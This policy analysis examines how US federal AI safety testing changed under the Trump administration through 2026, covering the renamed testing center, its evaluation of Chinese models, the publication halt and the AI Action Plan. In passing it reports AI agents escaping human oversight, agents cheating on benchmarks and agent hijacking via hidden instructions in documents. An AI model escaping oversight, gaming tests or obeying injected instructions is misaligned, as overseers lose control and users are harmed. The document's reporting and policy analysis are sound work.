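Testing was voluntary under Biden too, so the main change is in what outsiders can find out. The AI Safety Institute published its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute, which had since been renamed, from publishing its assessments, Transformer reported. The White House finished a framework for voluntary tests in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. That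 month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Some Republicans share this concern. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). He argued on competitive grounds that published research helps American developers build better models and tests.

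Finally, the advocates complain that officials now treat warnings as disloyalty. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump blamed new safety warnings on "a lot of negative forces". By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower pace. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", according to Mediaite's *Former Trump AI Adviser Torches President’s War on Anthropic*, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The Brennan Center thinks this warned the rest of the industry. Valerie Wirtschafter, a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, immediately saw the dispute as being about politics and the White House's perception of Anthropic as more "risk minded".

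Basu found people inside AI labs who feared that any warning about catastrophe would come to be seen as opposition to Trump. That has not happened everywhere. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Dario Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Sacks has backed a campaign operation of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher rules, but spending against candidates is ordinary politics, which is different from a government department acting against a company.

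### Why advocates call this dangerous

These grievances alone do not show that anyone else should care. The advocates' argument that others should begins with the stakes. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of groups wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories extended well beyond the usual safety organisations to include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

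If the risks are that large, the government needs to find a problem before release, because it may have no chance to correct it afterwards. The companies know most about their own models, and they earn money by releasing them. The letter's signatories complain that the companies have not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can see whether companies keep their commitments. They therefore want binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states still free to go further.

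Each loss makes the others worse. Suppose government testers and a developer disagree about a dangerous ability in a new model. Under the June order, the tests are voluntary and the government has at most 30 days, after which the developer can apparently release the model anyway. Inexperienced testers are less likely to notice the danger or persuade the developer of it. If they then keep their findings secret, Congress and outside researchers cannot catch the error. Employees who expect a warning to cause political trouble for their company have a reason to keep quiet, so the government also loses its best source of early warnings.

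Someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated can accept much of this, because competent testers could also show that a feared danger is absent. But the argument assumes that the people who lost access were independent experts, and the administration sees many of them as a faction with an agenda. The administration has a point about conflicts of interest, since Burns, as head of the testing center, would have overseen tests of models from two of his former employers. Anyone who discounts Andreessen's advice because of his financial stake has reason to ask questions about Burns's recent job at Anthropic too. The Commerce Department did not give this as its reason, however, and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

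### The survival view

The view that the advocates' aims had survived emerged in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Many advocates had expected the worst and liked what they read. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* (2025) that the safety community "generally applauded" the plan, and that Vance's remarks about European regulation had left the community unprepared for it.

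They were responding to recommendations on testing models for national security risks, on biosecurity, and on interpretability, the study of how an AI model arrives at its answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's recognition that the most powerful models might soon help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) also approved of the plan's support for setting standards and preparing for AI emergencies.

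The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, tried to explain in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* how the plan could please both sides. He argued that people worried about AI care mostly about what a government does, while many unworried people care mostly about its tone. The plan's tone was defiant, but he judged its actions wise. He thought the people who wrote it were preparing for human-level AI as best they could without saying so.

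Zvi also gave a reason to expect the work to last. Nobody can deploy a system they cannot rely on, so at present levels of spending, more safety research also makes AI more useful. An administration that wants to win a race against China therefore has its own reasons to fund tests and interpretability research, even if safety advocates have no allies in the White House.

That argument covers some risks much better than others. A general and a safety advocate can both worry about a model that helps terrorists make a virus, but they are less likely to agree about one that escapes its developers' control, and the plan did not discuss that danger directly. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, called the omission a "missed opportunity", though he thought parts of the plan were a step in the right direction. The testing center's change of name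 in June 2025 also moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", according to Carvao (2025), who still read it as a continued commitment to standards.

The plan was also only a set of recommendations, and Bullock wrote that its value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. Frazier doubted that the agencies could handle the work, because many of them, including the testing center's parent institute, had lost staff and morale. The loss of staff is the exclusion view's strongest objection to the survival view, because a recommendation has no effect if the people who could carry it out have left.

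Most of the praise dates from the week the plan came out. Fourteen months later, the organisations of Carson, Kleinman and Steinhauser all signed the letter to the Senate. Transformer, which had found the plan surprisingly good, published the view that the administration "has been able to sideline CAISI". This does not mean that those who praised the plan had misread it, because they were now judging what followed it, including a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight.

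A newer version of the survival view rests on access to the president. In autumn 2026, officials at the testing center, by then called CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings. Others argued that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, but it was the same under Biden.

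Trump has given this version some support. His Super Intelligence Force is to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force has told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Safety advocates want incident reporting. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, the council that Sacks co-chairs.

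Influence of this kind can disappear quickly. In spring 2026 Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, listened to the Treasury secretary's concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the administration's undisputed coordinator on AI for eight months, but she is no longer chief of staff.

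The White House denies that it has shut anyone out. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions from a variety of subject matter experts". Desai was defending technology leaders' direct access to Trump, which he credited with widening America's lead. He contrasted it with Biden's habit of "castigating" them, though Biden had met the heads of the leading AI companies in 2023. Desai named no safety advocate whom Trump had consulted, and the opinions he described could all have come from people who want to go faster.

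Officials also have a less political explanation for the clashes with Anthropic. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated to the June quarrel over the company's models, but that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. If so, Anthropic suffered mainly for being difficult to deal with rather than for its warnings about AI.

### Three meanings of "sidelined"

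People on both sides of this dispute talk past each other because they use "sidelined" for different things:

- **Loss of access.** Advocates lose government posts, or officials stop consulting them before making decisions.
- **Loss of policy content.** The government abandons measures that advocates want, such as testing before release.
- **Penalties for speaking.** Officials punish people or companies for their warnings or criticism, for example by taking away business.

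Advocates can lose standing with the government while their aims advance. Burns lost a post, but the center kept testing models. Anthropic lost Pentagon business in February 2026, and four months later Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. The order advanced one of Anthropic's main causes while the company was in deep trouble with the government, although Mythos's abilities probably did more for that cause than the company's arguments.

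Dean Ball, a more awkward case, helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House and later joined OpenAI. He condemned the measures against Anthropic as "attempted corporate murder", so he evidently thought that a government with a good plan could still treat a critic very badly. In July 2026 he predicted that the administration would try to make companies nervous about using Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him the industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy. Having shaped the administration's policy did not protect him when he commented on it, though the quarrel was about China, not catastrophic risk, and insults do far less harm than a lost contract.

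A defender of the administration can also admit, without contradiction, that advocates lost posts because every new president brings in new people, but deny that anyone was penalized for their opinions.

Loss of policy content is the hardest of the three to judge, because the answer depends on what current policy is compared with. The losses look moderate compared with what advocates had in 2024. Almost everything that the signatories of the Senate letter think the danger requires is missing, but it was missing under Biden too. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That is fair if "ground rules" means binding ones, but less fair if voluntary tests and incident reports count.

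### Questions that divide the two views

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the government still test frontier models well? | Staff numbers and qualifications, budgets, and a list of models tested before release |
| Do the tests change what developers do? | Test reports, compared with the changes developers made before release |
| Which recommendations in the AI Action Plan did agencies carry out? | Spending, research grants and published guidance |
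| Whom did officials consult before they decided? | Meeting records, and successive drafts of orders with the comments on them |
| Why did officials remove or reject particular people? | Internal messages and sworn testimony |
| Did the government act against Anthropic because of its views? | Court filings, and the treatment of other suppliers that asked for similar terms |
| Do people in AI labs now keep warnings to themselves? | Confidential surveys of staff, and the number of reports by whistleblowers over time |

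Some of these records are public, especially where Anthropic has gone to court, but others are not. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department for specific reasons for the testing center's changes of director, the removal of testing agreements from its website and the halt to its reports. Accounts conflict even on how Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left. Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted him, while the Associated Press reported that he resigned. Five Democratic senators had complained earlier in August about opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

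The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government has good reason to withhold information about how to defeat a model's safeguards, but that reason doesn't apply to why it replaced a director.

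## The AI Safety Institute after its renaming

The federal AI testing center is the easiest place to check the claim that safety work survived under another name. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Under all three names, its staff have tested whether AI models can do things that threaten national security. But since 2025 most of the evaluations they have published have been of Chinese models, and since 2026 White House officials have had a say in what they may publish.

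### Early 2025

The administration left the institute out of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The exclusion is consistent with Vance's message at the summit, but it is little evidence about the institute's testing, which did not depend on summits.

Press reports from the same months also described staff departures, fears of layoffs, and new instructions to research partners that left out the phrase "AI safety". These reports need more caution. Fears of layoffs are not evidence that layoffs happened. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures", but it gave no dates or numbers, so its report is not evidence that people left in early 2025 or of why they left.

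Whatever NIST, the center's parent institute, told its research partners in early 2025, it did later stop using the word "safety" with them. The best official evidence is from the end of May 2026, when NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The consortium was set up under Biden to help promote AI guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST said that the new name reflected "the group's newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. The consortium's six task groups were still to work on measuring and evaluating AI.

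The AI Safety Institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios reported that officials planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described its purpose at an awards ceremony, saying that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and adding that "we're not going to regulate it", according to a Deadline report quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Within a week, officials had dropped "safety" from the name. They seem to have decided what the office would do before choosing its name.

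### The new mandate, task by task

Lutnick announced the renaming on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

Lutnick's charge of regulation was mostly wrong, since the institute could not regulate anyone. His charge of censorship had slightly more basis, because the institute had worked on authenticating AI-generated content. He also kept national security as the center's test for AI models, which he said should "remain secure to our national security standards".

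The department then listed six tasks for the center. The table compares them with the mandate the department announced in November 2023 and with the institute's work in 2024.

| Task | Before 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating advanced models | The main task | Kept, for abilities that may threaten national security |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept as voluntary, and open to outside evaluators as well as developers |
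| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber and biology in the tests of 2024; all three in Biden's order | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Standards and guidance | For safety, security and testing | Kept for security, with help for industry on voluntary standards |
| Work with other agencies | Joint tests with security and health agencies | Kept, with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
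| Foreign models | Not in the mandate | Added: their abilities, their adoption, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with Britain's institute | Changed: opposing "burdensome" foreign rules and securing US dominance of international standards |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | In the mandate | Not listed |
| Places for researchers to test emerging risks | In the mandate | Not listed, though the center is to support "collaborative research" |

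The rows marked "kept" cover most of what safety advocates valued. The tasks missing from the new list matter less to them, and the center can continue a task without listing it. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's primary role seemed "more or less the same". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, understood Lutnick to mean that the center would not abandon safety concerns.

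However, the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks", which is a narrower idea of danger. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by asking it to write some. Demonstrating that a future model would evade its developers' control is much harder, since part of the worry is that such a model would behave well during testing. Biden's order had listed evading human control through deception as one of three marks of a dangerous model. Lutnick's list does not mention it, although he introduced his examples with "such as", which leaves room for it.

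The department did ask the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. Safety advocates would want the same search done on American models, because those could also pursue goals their developers never intended. The department's introduction also mentions finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems developed in the US. A director could use that language to justify testing American models for loss of control, but the mandate does not require it.

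### What the center tested

After the renaming, the center's public evaluations focused on its new task of assessing foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found serious security weaknesses. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that summer it evaluated GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, both by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI.

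All of these are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The center could therefore test them without the developer's permission and without sending its questions to a server in China. Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on servers they controlled. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that a mistake in their set-up was not making the model look worse than it was.

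CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the center's methods. The center tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics and compared it with American models. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance.

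By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It was about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table gives some of the underlying scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
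| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The software results are the best argument for having a government tester. Z.ai had described its model, GLM-5.2, as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On the public test, GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which the center wrote itself and keeps private, it was 19 points behind, and the center found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training a model, deliberately or by accident, on material that contains the answers, as can happen with a public test.

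The staff also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused practical work on developing an attack when the testers didn't say that the purpose was harmful. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. It did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. A program that searched for new attacks had more success, and the American models resisted that program better.

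The center warned that all of its safeguard results were a best case, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove the safeguards. If Chinese developers stay about four months behind in hacking ability, a downloadable model will offer criminals the help that an American model's safeguards denied them four months earlier. This result can support either winning the race with China, as the administration might argue, or seeking an agreement with it, as a safety advocate might.

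The center also kept working on testing methods. It published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which gives guidance on running automated tests of language models, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. Another publication covered the statistics of such tests, and a post on the center's research blog discussed AI agents that cheat on them. Cheating matters to people worried about loss of control because a model that finds an unintended route to a high score is doing on a small scale what Clark's racing boat did.

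This is recognisably the work that the AI Safety Institute did in 2024, on a larger scale. The main difference is which models are evaluated. The institute reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, American models that it had tested before release. The center's list of publications on NIST's website shows no evaluation report devoted to an American model between the o1 report of December 2024 and June 2026. American models appear in the reports on Chinese models, but for comparison. Testing a model that is already on the internet can warn buyers, but it cannot do what advocates mainly want from a government tester, which is to delay a release or get problems fixed before it.

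### Agreements with companies

The center continued to work with American developers behind the scenes. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the testers used versions without the outer layer of safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. The public cannot get those versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably provided them. That would mean both companies were still giving the center special access in mid-2026, although the Pentagon had by then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

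In spring 2026 the center announced new agreements to test models, then took the announcement down soon after. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the center had been instructed to remove it while the White House worked out its executive order on frontier models. This explanation rests on a single anonymous source, though Representative Khanna also asked about the removal in his August letter. The removal did not in itself cancel the agreements, and the tests may well have gone ahead, but outsiders lost an easy way to find out which companies had agreed to what.

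Other agreements attracted less attention. One is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under another, the center helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems for USAi, a service that offers AI models to federal agencies. This agreement could matter more than it seems to, because although the center can't compel developers to submit to tests, those that want federal customers have a commercial reason to cooperate with the people who advise the buyer.

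### The halt on publication

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put Trump's new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The center was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

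*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a halt to reports on the abilities of leading models. The administration halted the reports because officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons.

This reason has some merit. A detailed evaluation could show criminals which model is best at attacking a given kind of software, or which company's safeguards are weakest. The risk grows as models improve. Publishing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking scores in 2024 probably did little harm, but publishing exactly where Mythos succeeds might do more.

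But the reason supports editing reports better than it supports withholding them. The 2024 reports gave scores and general findings without explaining how to carry out any attack, and developers publish similar scores themselves to advertise their models. The center could also have addressed the concern by giving a company time to fix a weakness before describing it, as security researchers routinely do with software flaws.

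In the order, Trump gave the job of building classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and did not mention the center. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought he was assigning a new group work that the center already did. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask "whether the center's role is being reduced or simply redefined". The Commerce Department declined to answer that question. The White House said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

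On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026) raised the clearest objection, a competitive one, with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. His main example was the center's work on DeepSeek, which he credited with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the center, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

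The center was publishing again three weeks later, whether or not Cairncross and Kratsios wrote back. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and later assessed GLM-5.3, which had come out in August. It also published an account of joint work with its British counterpart. ABC News's November statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Either officials relaxed the halt or they had never meant it to cover Chinese models.

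Exempting Chinese models would make some sense on security grounds. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so a report from the center gives an attacker little new information. An exemption would also suit an administration that wants buyers to choose American AI. But the security reason does not fully explain the July report, which includes the hacking scores of Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials. If those scores were safe to publish in a report about a Chinese model, it is hard to see why a similar summary about an American model would be dangerous.

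The halt also mattered less than it might seem, because the center had published so little about American models in the previous year and a half. The officials mostly stopped possible future reports, just as American models were becoming dangerous enough for such reports to be important.

### A new name and a new line of command

The second renaming changed even less than the first. In autumn 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and the center's new name uses that term. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick had announced, with "SI" in place of "AI" and one other small change, to the description of the NIST staff who help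 with standards. "Superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than any person, which is what many safety advocates fear most. The center uses the term for any AI system, so the new name does not show that it has adopted their concerns.

The center's publications that autumn are a better sign. In October it joined CISA and the NSA in advising organisations on preparing for and managing incidents with AI systems (NSA (2026)). The center's version covers incidents during the training and evaluation of models. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend (2026)) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. A "rogue" agent is one that acts outside its developers' control. Lutnick's mandate, sixteen months earlier, had not named this danger.

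They did so after a summer in which several AI agents had escaped oversight, so the danger was already "demonstrable" in the plainest sense. This gives some support to the view that safety work returns when events require it, whatever officials call it. But a government that waits for a danger to be "demonstrable" will prepare for it only after it has appeared.

On 24 November the center asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In AI testing, uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift is the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon.

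The change in who directs the staff is more important than the change of name. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official, however, described a friendlier relationship, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

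If the Commerce official was right, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it in June to stop publishing. His instruction then looks more like an order from a manager than interference by another part of the government. If so, the center's staff also now answer, at least informally, to one of the people who restricted their work.

The move may have returned the center to testing frontier models. In October, Reuters reported that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. An executive order four months earlier had not mentioned the center. Its role remains unclear because the White House has kept the framework secret.

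### Capacity and independence

The center's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, but it now also has to assess foreign models, follow international competition in AI and oppose foreign rules. Models have also become much harder to test. If a technical employee costs a hypothetical $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing.

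It has also lacked a permanent head since Chris Fall, Burns's successor, left. The head of NIST has been filling in. A part-time director can keep tests running but is less able to argue for money or resist White House instructions.

The center's staff did the GLM-5.2 assessment competently. They finished it 22 days after the model's release, wrote some of their own tests, checked their set-up against the developer's results and were open about the limits of their methods. They can clearly still evaluate a model close to the frontier. Outsiders cannot tell how many such evaluations they can do at once, or whether they get enough time with American models before release to do work of the same quality.

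OpenAI is among those who want the center to have more money and support, which is evidence against the idea that industry wants it weak. A company may prefer one federal tester to fifty state regulators, and a favourable result from a respected laboratory is good advertising. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that developers have good grounds for raising alarms but also gain from boasting about what their models can do, so the government needs to be able to check their claims. His argument should appeal to someone like David Sacks, who suspects that companies exaggerate the danger, because he needs independent tests to prove it as much as the advocates need them to prove the opposite.

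The AI Safety Institute was always part of the executive branch, and no law protected its findings. Raimondo could have stopped its reports but didn't, and those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out within weeks of the tests. But since June 2026, officials whose main job is to promote American AI and protect national security have, in practice, decided whether to publish. Both aims are legitimate, and both give those officials reasons to withhold an embarrassing result about an American model. There is no public evidence that they have altered or suppressed a particular finding.

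ABC News compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its results and sets national standards. If it kept the results from the public, manufacturers might still use them to build better cars, but buyers could not use them to choose a safer car, and nobody could check whether manufacturers had fixed the problems. AI testing in the US is now close to that situation, and it also lacks national standards.

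If a developer releases a powerful new model and the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell what happened. The testers may have found no serious problem, found one that the developer then fixed, or found one that the developer ignored, or they may never have tested the model. These cases call for very different responses from Congress. A list of the models tested, with dates but no results, would at least show whether the center had tested the model, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

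## What the AI Action Plan took up and left out

In July 2025, seven weeks after the AI Safety Institute was renamed, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan is the best evidence on whether safety advocates lost on policy substance, because it covers most of federal AI policy and several safety organisations had sent the White House written recommendations for it. The plan included much of the research and testing they had asked for, but no new legal duties for AI developers.

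### How the White House made the plan

On 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179, the White House science office (OSTP) asked the public for comments and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) said the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

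Most of the responses were about copyright. The think tank IFP used AI to extract the recommendations from every response. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 93% of the responses, and about 95% of those individual responses concerned AI and copyright, often the effects on artists. Over 90% of the individual responses were very short and negative. IFP identified 721 responses from organisations as likely to contain real policy ideas, and drew 4,784 recommendations from them.

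Of those recommendations, 605, or about one in eight, were about gathering evidence of AI's risks, a subject close to the safety advocates' programme. They included standard tests by developers or outside auditors, incident reporting, interpretability research, and proper funding for a hub of government experts such as the AI Safety Institute. But IFP found that frontier developers tended to avoid the subject.

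In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) similarly found that safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry's comments, with Anthropic a notable exception. They used a different method: a language model assigned each response up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk, and they read 45 responses closely themselves.

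Carvão and colleagues may have undercounted safety advocates. They told the model to attribute a comment to a national security hawk if it stressed American leadership in a global contest, and safety groups had good reason to write to this White House in those terms. In a trial, two different models gave the same worldview label about 85% of the time, but both could have mislabeled the same comments.

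The White House left several common requests out of the plan. The plan does not mention copyright, as *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out. IAPP compared the plan with some 755 comments from organisations. It found that the White House had also left out a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, both common requests, while giving top priority to "woke AI", which few organisations had raised. Safety advocates were thus among many groups whose requests the White House passed over. Where the plan matches a request, officials may already have wanted the same thing.

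### The three pillars

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP; Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser; and David Sacks. It has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, research, and the use of AI by business and government. The second, infrastructure, mainly covers data centers, electricity and chip factories. The third, diplomacy and security, includes exports of American AI and controls on what China can buy.

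The introduction to the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) also lists principles that apply to all the pillars. One is to prevent the misuse or theft of advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That wording is broad enough to include loss of control but does not name it.

### What safety advocates welcomed

Research on interpretability, control and robustness drew some of the warmest praise. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within set limits even if its developers cannot fully trust it. Robustness is a system's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) assigns a research programme on all three to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, working with the testing center and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also calls on several departments to organise a hackathon where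 academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

Officials justified this research on practical grounds, writing that technologists often cannot explain a model's output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. A safety advocate could have made the same diagnosis, but might have concluded that developers should wait until they understand their systems. The White House concluded that the government should pay for research so that it could use those systems sooner.

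The White House also wanted an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST was to write guidelines for agencies to test AI for their own purposes, and to develop the science of measurement with the Energy Department and the NSF. The testing center was to bring researchers and agencies together at least twice a year. Transformer noted that better tests are useful only if companies run them, which no one was requiring them to do.

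The plan called for the testing center to lead evaluations, together with developers, of whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Officials reasoned that American models were the most advanced, so their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This is a good argument for testing American models first, and it makes it seem odd that the center's later published work is almost entirely about Chinese models.

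The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the inclusion of this work critical. It also explained that most frontier systems are language models, whose biological risks differ from those of specialised models trained on biological data. Testing only frontier systems could miss the specialised models, which Biden's order had covered with a much lower reporting threshold.

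The plan is firmest on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen orders by checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen well, and that the government enforce this rule instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". OSTP was to help suppliers share data on suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to order from another.

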